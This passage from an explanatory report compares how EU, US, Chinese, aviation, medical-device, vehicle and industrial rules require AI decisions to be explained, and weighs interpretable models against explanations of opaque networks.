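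But the letter must include every input the network used. If the network also used the applicant's postcode, the list of four facts would be false even if the figures were accurate. Even a faithful letter does not show whether the network makes more errors for some groups of applicants than for others.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a benefits officer genuinely weighs a score against other evidence before deciding. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers many such cases, because it applies to decisions that people take "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The organisation using the system must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This duty applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers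 harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right in Article 86 covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes hiring and managing workers, judging creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Article 86 doesn't cover a network that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. A patient whose X-ray stayed too long in a hospital's queue would therefore have no claim under the article, unless the queue counts as emergency triage, which Annex III lists.

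Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act set duties for the provider, the company that develops the system. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately, and the provider must supply instructions covering its accuracy, limits and known risks. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly, guard against over-relying on it, and override it. Experiments are needed to show whether overseers can do this with the explanations they receive. Neither article requires anyone to explain what the network's weights do.

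Official standards do not yet define "sufficiently transparent" either. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply.

These delays are one reason the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Aircraft follow aviation law instead. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the core requirements as unchanged.

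A system already in use before the relevant date is subject to the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that launches a network in November 2027 and makes no significant change to its design could stay outside them. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a benefits agency, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general date, and the Omnibus did not set a different one for Article 86. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. The most natural reading is that the right would apply to few, if any, systems before then, though a court could disagree.

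The scope of these duties depends on which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. On 20 November, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that the Commission had not adopted the final version. The guidelines will not be binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says national authorities are expected to follow them.

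Under the draft, having a person involved in the decision does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk. A provider also cannot avoid the classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms if its marketing promotes them. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but as Legal 500 points out, this exemption never applies to systems that profile people, such as a network that predicts whether a particular person will repay a loan.

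### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of "specific reasons". Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the creditor generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must identify the main grounds for refusal. The regulation states that it is not enough to say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so the second letter above would fail in the United States as well.

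A much shorter notice than the first letter could comply. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender could simply write "amount of existing repayments" and "missed payments". It must still name the factors that actually determined the score, even if their connection with repayment is not obvious. For a points-based scorecard, the commentary allows the lender to choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. A network does not assign points to each factor, so the lender needs an attribution method to rank them, and the accuracy of the notice depends on that method.

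The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In May 2022 it said that a creditor may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents the creditor from giving specific and accurate reasons. In September 2023 it added that creditors may not pick the closest reason on the Bureau's sample form if that is not the real reason. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of each circular before citing it. The duty to give reasons applies either way, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars interpreted.

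This American duty to give specific reasons covers only credit, not criminal sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing a man to prison. The program's maker kept the weighting of the factors secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and said that the score must not determine the sentence, but it did not give the defendant a right to know how the program had weighed the facts about him.

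### China's Article 24

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires organisations that automate decisions using personal information to keep the process transparent and the results fair. It also forbids unreasonable differences in price or other terms of trade. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means.

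In Article 24, the word "solely" limits the right to refuse but not the right to an explanation, so the Chinese right to an explanation is, as worded, broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. The duty to explain is also in the binding text, which avoids the European dispute over recital 71. But Article 24 does not say what the explanation must contain. The first letter to the refused borrower would be a reasonable answer to a request for one. However, the article has no standard as exact as the Luxembourg court's "actually applied" to stop a company from sending something vaguer.

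## Safety rules for aircraft, medical devices and vehicles

Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and vehicles have to decide before a system enters service whether it will be safe enough throughout its operating domain, whereas a lender can explain a refusal to the applicant afterwards. Some of these regulators ask for explanations, but they rely much more on tests, monitoring and records. The European Union's aviation agency, EASA, has set out its expectations in the most detail.

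### EASA's levels of automation

EASA's Concept Paper sorts systems into levels by how much authority people give them. Issue 02, published in March 2024, sets objectives for Levels 1 and 2 and only outlines Level 3.

| Level | Who decides and acts | EASA's example | What the operator needs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, with better information | A display that points out nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond the existing rules for displays |
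| 1B | The person, with the system's suggestions | An assistant that suggests where to divert | Enough to judge the suggestion |
| 2A | The system does tasks fixed in advance, under the person's oversight | Automatic configuration for an approach | What the system decided or did, and why |
| 2B | Both, reassigning tasks as they work | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate a plan |
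| 3A | The system, though a person can override it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to decide when to override |
| 3B | The system alone | A fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no operator |

Operators need more explanation as the system's authority grows, but they need none at Level 3B. Developers, certifiers and investigators need explanations at every level, and EASA expects to adjust that requirement mainly according to how critical the system is to safety.

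Aviation engineers give each piece of hardware or software a development assurance level, with A for items whose failure could be catastrophic. On aircraft, EASA will at first accept networks trained on labelled data only at level C or below, and those trained without labels only at level D. It set these limits because it has little operating experience with networks and there is no agreed way yet for applicants to meet some of the hardest objectives at the higher levels. The network's weights must also stay fixed after approval, so a system that keeps learning in service does not qualify.

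### Explanations for developers and investigators

EASA developed part of this approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the joint project, on a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. The project centres on "learning assurance", the planned work of finding and correcting errors in how a system learns and showing that it performs well enough on new data. The developer collects and labels data to match the requirements, trains the network, checks it on test data, transfers it to the aircraft's computer and checks it again. A separate step then verifies that the team used the data correctly throughout. The team examined explanation methods partly to see which gaps in this process the methods could fill.

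In the Concept Paper, EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, which it considers impractical without confidence in a system's performance. It also concedes that learning assurance may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough. Nine objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-09, address what developers, certifiers and investigators need.

Only three of the nine concern explanations of the model. The applicant should list the people other than operators who need explanations (EXP-01) and state what each of them needs (EXP-02). At a minimum, the explanations should help clarify the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias, and show that the network has no unintended behaviour. The applicant should then identify and document suitable methods (EXP-03). As illustrative examples for image networks, EASA mentions pictures of what each internal filter responds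 to and maps of the pixels that influenced an output.

If the developers of the aircraft detector find that its score depends on the horizon as well as on the other aircraft, they could collect images of aircraft against the ground and retrain the network. EXP-03 leads them to look for such a problem but sets no minimum faithfulness for the map that reveals it. A purchaser who wants a minimum has to write it into the contract, as the hospital group did with its 90% threshold.

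The other objectives concern confidence, monitoring and records. The system should indicate how confident it is in its output (EXP-04). It should also monitor whether its inputs lie within the operating domain (EXP-05), whether its outputs stay within the specified limits (EXP-06), and whether its confidence is high enough (EXP-07). The applicant should include the monitoring results in the recorded data (EXP-08). None of this requires anyone to know how the network works. For example, a detector could warn that fog has made visibility worse than in any of its training data, even if nobody can explain its detections.

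EXP-09 covers the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. Airlines use these records to monitor safety in daily operation, manufacturers use them to look for gradual changes in the inputs, and investigators use them to reconstruct accidents. An airborne system should store the records on a memory device that can survive a crash. Investigators should be able to recover the sequence of inputs and outputs and any breakdown in communication between the pilot and the system. They can then rerun the same network on the same inputs, but they still need an explanation method to find out why it gave a wrong answer.

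EASA sets 16 objectives for the learning process alone, LM-01 to LM-16. Most of them concern training, performance and tests. One is to analyse how stable the learning algorithm is, including the effect of the random starting weights. This would help to reveal the differences between retrained copies that D'Amour and colleagues found. Another is to provide test results that cover every pair of operating conditions. With ten conditions divided into four ranges each, there are 720 combinations of two values, compared with more than a million combinations of all ten. Testing every pair could still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide.

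### Explanations for pilots and controllers

Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need what EASA calls operational explainability. The applicant should decide for each relevant output whether the user needs an explanation (EXP-10) and present any explanation clearly and unambiguously (EXP-11). The user should be able to judge from the explanation whether the decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12). EASA suggests that an explanation might include the system's goal, the factors it considered and their weights, the sources of its data, and any trade-off between cost and risk.

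Suppose a diversion assistant gives the pilot a useful message, such as "Airport B: visibility at A below minimum; fuel reserve at B 48 minutes". The pilot can check both facts. But if the assistant actually chose B because it was cheaper for the airline, the message is unfaithful, even though both facts are true and relevant. EASA says applicants should assess explanations for validity, as well as understandability, relevance, level of detail and timing.

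The applicant should match an explanation's level of detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust in the system (EXP-13). If the system allows customisation, users should be able to change the level of detail (EXP-14). They should also get explanations at a suitable time (EXP-15) and be able to ask for more (EXP-16). A long explanation can slow down a pilot in an emergency, while a very short one may leave the pilot unable to judge the system's decision. Training can help, because a pilot who has learned how the system usually behaves can often work out the reason for an action without a message. EASA calls this "latent explainability".

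### The demand for generalisation bounds

In objective LM-04, EASA asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which are the limits on the generalisation gap discussed earlier. Under LM-14, applicants then check the stated limits on the test data.

EASA considers these bounds "often too large" for neural networks, so for now it accepts a bound from a large separate test set instead. In practice, an applicant can therefore meet LM-04 with a well-designed statistical test and a justification of the sample, without any insight into the network.

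The required test size depends on the failure rate allowed for the aircraft. With 100,000 independent test images, the measured error rate is within about half a percentage point of the true rate, at 99% confidence. On large aeroplanes, however, a failure with "major" effects, the category that usually leads to level C, should occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Even to show at the same confidence that a network's error rate is below one in 100,000 images, an applicant would need about 460,000 independent images without a single error. Successive images from one flight are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent images.

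An error on one image doesn't always cause a failure, because software that tracks an aircraft from frame to frame can compensate for a missed detection. The applicant therefore has to include the network's error rate in a safety assessment of the whole system.

The Concept Paper also covers a change of location, which resembles the hospital group's plan to use its network at a third hospital. If an applicant wants to use a function at a different airport from the one EASA approved it for, LM-04 applies again, as do the performance and robustness tests. The applicant can keep the earlier analysis of who needs explanations and why, but should review the explanation methods.

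### When the black box stays closed

EASA accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective on explainability and learning assurance. When they can't, they have to decide whether the remaining risk requires another layer of protection (SRM-01) and, if so, provide it (SRM-02). For example, a conventional monitor could check the network's output and switch to a traditional backup system when something is wrong. The user might also be able to switch the network off.

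This is the clearest statement in the framework that other safeguards may replace part of an explanation. However, the backup must be sufficiently independent of the network, and it cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics assessment. Some developers instead check a small network exhaustively, which is another form of evidence that does not depend on explanation.

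### What is binding in aviation and what is draft

Applicants already have to comply with EU aviation safety law, but the objectives above are not yet binding. EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. EASA can still apply the objectives to an individual project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle a certification question. National regulators can add special conditions where the usual specifications are insufficient. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, for example, states that the specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

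EASA began formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice covers detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, according to its full title in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA based the work on Issue 02, according to the terms of reference in its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The proposal is EASA's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

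The NPA provides a general framework for all areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that a second proposal will connect this framework to the existing aviation rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. EASA (2026) listed only the first proposal in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities.

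EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on 3 June 2026, invited comments until 12 August, and described it as the last Concept Paper under its current plan (EASA, 2026). Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. EASA's September paper also includes a Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information without interacting with an operator or influencing decisions. Applicants should treat both papers as a sign of where the rules are heading.

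SAE International and EUROCAE, which write engineering standards for aviation, are jointly drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain AI. EASA expects such standards to supply some of the missing methods for showing compliance. Until then, applicants must agree on many of those methods with the agency case by case.

### Medical devices in the United States

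Whether some clinical software is regulated as a medical device can depend on whether it explains its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments. It must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

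A program that recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic might show the patient's kidney function and the relevant clinical guideline. A doctor can check both and reach the same conclusion without the program. In its guidance on this kind of independent review, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the studies that support it. The doctor does not have to follow every internal calculation. The FDA also considers that someone making an urgent decision may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

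The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

The X-ray network fails the first condition because it analyses images, so even a perfectly faithful explanation would not exempt it. In the United States it would probably fall under section 892.2080 of the FDA's device regulations, a binding rule for software that prioritises radiology images. The manufacturer must describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limitations. It must also show through tests that the software prioritises images effectively, with enough cases to estimate performance for important subgroups, including images acquired in different ways. For a network intended for portable scanners, this rule requires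 the results that the hospital group lacks. It does not require shading or any other explanation of why a particular film scored 0.7.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software that recommends what manufacturers should submit for review. It covers the data, model development, performance in different patient groups, information for users, and monitoring after release. It also includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, performance and limitations. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers even in its final form, and a final version may have since replaced this draft.

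The transparency principles that American, Canadian and British regulators jointly issued in June 2024 are also non-binding. They recommend giving users information about a device's logic, but only "when available". A manufacturer that cannot explain how its network reaches an output can therefore still follow the principles if it clearly communicates the device's intended use, development, performance and limits.

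Manufacturers can ask the FDA to authorise future changes in advance, such as retraining on new data. They must specify the changes, their risks, and the tests each new version has to pass. They can then replace a network without explaining how the new weights differ from the old ones, so the value of the arrangement depends on whether the tests include difficult conditions.

### Road vehicles and industrial control

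In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) before there is enough agreement for a full standard. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires it. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts two older standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from inadequate design when nothing has malfunctioned.

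A network that misses pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk is an example of the second problem. No component has broken, so a conventional fault check would find nothing. The development team has to derive a requirement for the network from the hazard, make sure the data include enough such pedestrians, test the result, and monitor vehicles after sale. It then uses this evidence to argue that the risk is acceptable. Explanations can strengthen the argument, for instance by showing that the network relies on street lamps, but ISO/PAS 8800 has no general requirement that the network be interpretable.

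Industrial control engineers start from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard on functional safety. Engineers commonly read its 2010 edition as advising against AI in safety functions, even for diagnostics. They therefore keep the network separate from the safety function. For example, a network might plan a robot arm's movements while a conventional circuit stops the arm whenever someone crosses a light beam. Because the safety requirement applies to the circuit, an assessor can approve the arrangement without understanding how the network plans movements. This works only if the machine can reach a safe state, for example by stopping, which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

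In January 2024 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on functional safety and AI. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI controller, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It also sorts AI technologies into three groups: those that fit existing safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which nobody has yet identified enough suitable methods. A deep neural network usually falls outside the first group, because its developers cannot trace a requirement to particular weights. The report contains only guidance, but ISO and IEC intend to set requirements in a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

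From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will treat software that performs a safety function as a safety component, so developers of neural networks that perform such functions will have legal duties of their own.

### The sectors compared

| Sector | What must be explained | To whom | What may stand in for explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, under EASA's draft framework | How inputs relate to outputs, including bias and unintended behaviour | Developers, certifiers and investigators | Tests and monitoring, with a conventional backup for the remaining risk |
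| | The reasons for outputs that affect a task | Pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers, from Level 1B | Training and a way to switch the system off, for part of the need |
| US medical devices | Purpose, inputs, outputs, main components and limits; the logic when available | The FDA and users | Test results for relevant patients and equipment, and monitoring after release |
| US clinical software outside device regulation | The basis of each recommendation | The health professional | Nothing: if the professional cannot review the basis, the exemption does not apply |
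| Road vehicles, under ISO/PAS 8800 | Why the risk from the AI component is acceptable | The carmaker's safety assessors | Evidence that the data cover the operating domain, tests, and monitoring on the road |
| Industrial control, under IEC 61508 | How the safety function works and how it can fail | The safety assessor | A conventional safety function that can stop the machine whatever the network does |

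## Choosing a model that can be read or explaining one that cannot

Most of the safeguards in that table allow a developer to use a network that nobody can read, but the developer can first ask whether the task needs one. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that people can read its structure directly and need no separate explanation. With an opaque network, someone has to explain the outputs afterwards and test whether the explanations are faithful.

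### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should use readable models when decisions seriously affect people's lives. Her argument depends most on the claim that, contrary to what many developers assume, a model doesn't have to be complicated to be accurate, particularly when it uses structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests.

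Her main example is COMPAS, the sentencing program in the *Loomis* case, which uses more than 130 factors. Three rules performed about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the example does not show that short rules can match a neural network.

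Rudin adds that reading a model can help people make it more accurate. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved accuracy more by reading the models to find faults in the data and then correcting those faults.

Rudin also conjectures that accurate readable models exist in many fields. A finite dataset usually allows many different models to fit about equally well, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their 50 image classifiers. If that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a readable one.

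Rudin first argues that explanations of opaque models cannot be completely faithful. An explanation that matched a model everywhere would be the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user cannot tell which explanations to ignore. This is a strong objection to a simplified copy of a whole model, but a narrower statement can be exactly true. The lender in the earlier example could say that repayments of €380 or less would have changed the result, because it had rerun the network to check. Rudin objects to such statements for a different reason, that they do not help anyone weigh circumstances missing from the database.

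An explanation can also leave out too much. Rudin shows a heatmap of the pixels behind a network's score for "Siberian husky", next to a nearly identical heatmap for "transverse flute". The maps show where the evidence is but not how the network used it.

Opaque models make human errors harder to catch. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. If clerks have a 1% chance of entering each of its 130 factors wrongly, about 73% of the questionnaires will contain at least one error.

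Rudin considers a rule against selling an opaque model for some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. A milder version would require sellers to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She accepts that readable models can take more computing and expertise to build. She had not yet found a high-stakes task that required a fully opaque model, but the examples she gives from her own work are in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data comes in tables.

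### The asthma pattern

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that shows why being able to read a model matters. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. On one dataset, neural networks scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple formula with one weight per feature, scored 0.77.

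The researchers also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. According to one rule, asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there reduced their death rate to below average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

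Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care and a model scored better if it had learned the pattern. The neural networks had almost certainly learned it too, but no single weight represented it. The team knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, such as retraining them without that feature, but could not find out what else needed correcting. For that reason, the team rejected the networks and chose logistic regression.

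Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The model learned the asthma pattern and linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, perhaps because those patients get care sooner. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, suggests that the 1990s network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease without anyone noticing.

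The readable model showed the pattern but not its cause. Doctors recognised the error because they knew that asthma is dangerous, and someone who knew how the hospitals treated these patients could explain it. Doctors might have missed a false pattern that seemed medically plausible.

### Additive models and the evidence from tables

Caruana and colleagues used an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

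log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that training fits to one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair of features. A doctor can look at every curve. For example, the baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If everything else contributes zero, the total is −0.85 and the risk is 30%.

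An expert can also edit the model. Setting the asthma curve to zero removes the false benefit, but the model then assigns asthma no risk. To raise the curve above zero, the expert must choose a value that the data do not supply. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another repair, in which developers add the missing feature and retrain the model. But if that feature is the intensity of care, the hospital will not know its value when the patient arrives.

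This model was about as accurate as opaque ones. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. The 1990s networks had an AUC about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these patients, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

Recent comparisons give less uniform results. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) tested the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used additive model, on 24 real datasets. The EBM had an average AUC of 0.908, compared with 0.909 for LightGBM and 0.908 for XGBoost, two leading opaque methods based on decision trees.

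The EBM did worse in *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark that gives methods Elo ratings, as in chess. It scored 1292, against 1532 for LightGBM and 1569 for a neural network called RealMLP. On the usual Elo scale, the network would beat the EBM on about five of every six datasets. An Elo rating reflects how often a method wins but not by how much, so frequent small losses could produce this gap. *TabArena* also estimates that the best method on each dataset has, on average, 14.4% lower error than the EBM and 6.4% lower error than RealMLP, so the difference between the two is not always negligible.

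The gap may have grown since then. In the version of the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), networks trained in advance to handle many different tables rank highest. The best, Kumo-Tabular, wins about 95% of its comparisons.

Additive models are weakest when the answer depends on several features acting together, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes. A model built from single-feature curves and pairwise terms cannot represent a risk that appears only when three conditions coincide. A developer cannot tell from averages across datasets whether a particular task has such interactions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, so a developer should try several.

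A model that is readable in principle may be too large to read. Krishnamoorthy's EBMs had an average of 2,278 table entries to inspect. RuleFit, which produces a list of weighted rules, needed only 133 terms and had an AUC of 0.900. A purchaser who wants doctors to check the whole model might accept RuleFit's lower AUC.

### Images, prototypes and concepts

A curve for each feature does not help with images or recorded speech, because a single pixel's brightness or a single audio sample means nothing by itself. Text poses a similar problem because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Neural networks perform best on such data because they learn useful features for themselves. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and proposes making part of the network readable.

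One such design compares the input with learned prototypes. An ordinary network first turns each region of the image into a list of numbers. During training, the network also learns prototypes from parts of the training images, such as the head of a particular bird. For a new image, it measures how similar each region is to each prototype and scores each species by a weighted sum of the similarities. A user sees the matching region next to the prototype, and this comparison is part of the network's computation. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from.

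Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, in *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*, applied this idea to pedestrian detection. Their network has four prototypes, each a list of 256 numbers that represents the features at the centre of a pedestrian. It converts the distance d between a prototype and a point in the image into a similarity:

s = log((d + 1) / (d + 0.0001))

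A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4, and a distance of 1 gives 0.7. The network reports a pedestrian when the weighted similarities are high enough. Feifel and colleagues could therefore trace requirements to particular learned parameters, which partly restores the traceability that safety evidence usually includes and that machine learning disrupts.

How much accuracy the prototype network loses depends on which detector it is compared with. On a standard set of street images, its average miss rate was 13.78%, compared with 11.00% for the full detector it was based on. But the full detector used two refinements that the prototype network lacked. A simplified version without them missed about 15%, so adding prototypes did not reduce accuracy in the closer comparison. For small pedestrians, the prototype network missed 20.7% and the full detector 16.0%.

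Feifel and colleagues acknowledge that the stage that turns pixels into features remains unreadable. A prototype can therefore look right to a person while the network matches something else. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues produced misleading comparisons in a prototype network, both with deliberately altered images and with the faint traces left by JPEG compression. An X-ray prototype that seems to show the edge of a collapsed lung might respond to the exposure typical of a portable scanner. Rudin mentions a real network that used the word "portable" on X-rays.

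A concept bottleneck model bases its answer on named concepts instead of example images. One network predicts concepts that people have chosen and labelled, and a second, usually simpler model calculates the answer from those concept scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained such models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs. The models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. A doctor who noticed a wrong concept score could correct it, and the model would recalculate the grade.

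Concept scores can carry unintended information, however. A network might give "bone spur" a score of 0.31 on films from one hospital and 0.34 on films from another. A doctor would read both as "probably not", but the second model can use the difference to identify the hospital. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this kind of leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). In one experiment, the only concepts were whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. On images of other digits, the scores still predicted better than chance whether the digit was odd or even.

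Developers can round each score to yes or no, which leaves less room for leakage but may reduce accuracy. They can also check whether the scores predict something they should not, such as the type of scanner.

### Language models trained to be sparse

Researchers have also tried to make language models easier to read by restricting them during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set most of a model's weights to zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right mark to close a quotation in computer code, they could trace a short path through the model. They estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal capability. They had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while leading language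 models have many billions.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active units instead of the connections. They trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 units in one part of each layer to be active at a time. They measured readability by having another language model describe what activated each unit and then use the description to predict when the unit would be active. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many units in that part of each layer to match the ordinary model's loss.

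The researchers could often trace individual predictions too. In one story about a hungry boy, 11 units were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability that the model gave to the word "eat". But when the researchers switched those units off, 20% of the probability remained, so the 11 units did not fully explain the prediction. These models are useful for research, but nobody has shown that the approach works for a language model capable enough to summarise medical records. Developers who need a model that capable still have to use an opaque one and examine its internal workings afterwards.

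### A procedure for choosing

The choice should start with the type of data. If the inputs are named measurements in a table, the developer should build several readable models and tune them as carefully as the opaque one. For images, speech or text, the developer can try models based on prototypes or concepts, but should state which stages remain unreadable. Sometimes a network can extract a few measurements that people can check, and a readable model can use them to make the decision.

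The developer should then measure the loss of accuracy on the same test cases in terms of the hazard, since an average AUC is too general. The hospital group needs to know how many films of collapsed lungs each model misses when both produce the same number of false marks. The test should include films from the third hospital, because an opaque model may do better at the original two by relying on a pattern like the one for asthma.

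Last, the developer should estimate the harm that the loss of accuracy would cause. Suppose the opaque X-ray network misses 60 of 1,000 films showing a collapsed lung and a concept bottleneck model misses 90. If the hospitals take 400 such films a year, the more readable model would leave 12 more patients waiting in the ordinary queue. Because the first stage of that model is still opaque, the added harm would be good reason to choose the opaque network and demand other evidence of safety. For pneumonia admissions, where the additive model matched the best alternatives, the same procedure leads to choosing the readable model.

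If the loss of accuracy is too small to measure reliably, the developer should choose the readable model, since its errors are easier to find and correct. A purchaser can also write Rudin's milder proposal into the contract, requiring anyone who offers an opaque model to report how the best readable model they tried performed on the same cases.

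## Explaining a single output and testing the explanation

A developer who chooses an opaque network can still explain its individual outputs afterwards. Most methods produce an attribution, like the shading on the hospital group's X-rays. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Both are usually quick to compute, but checking whether they are faithful to what the network computed takes much longer.

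### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

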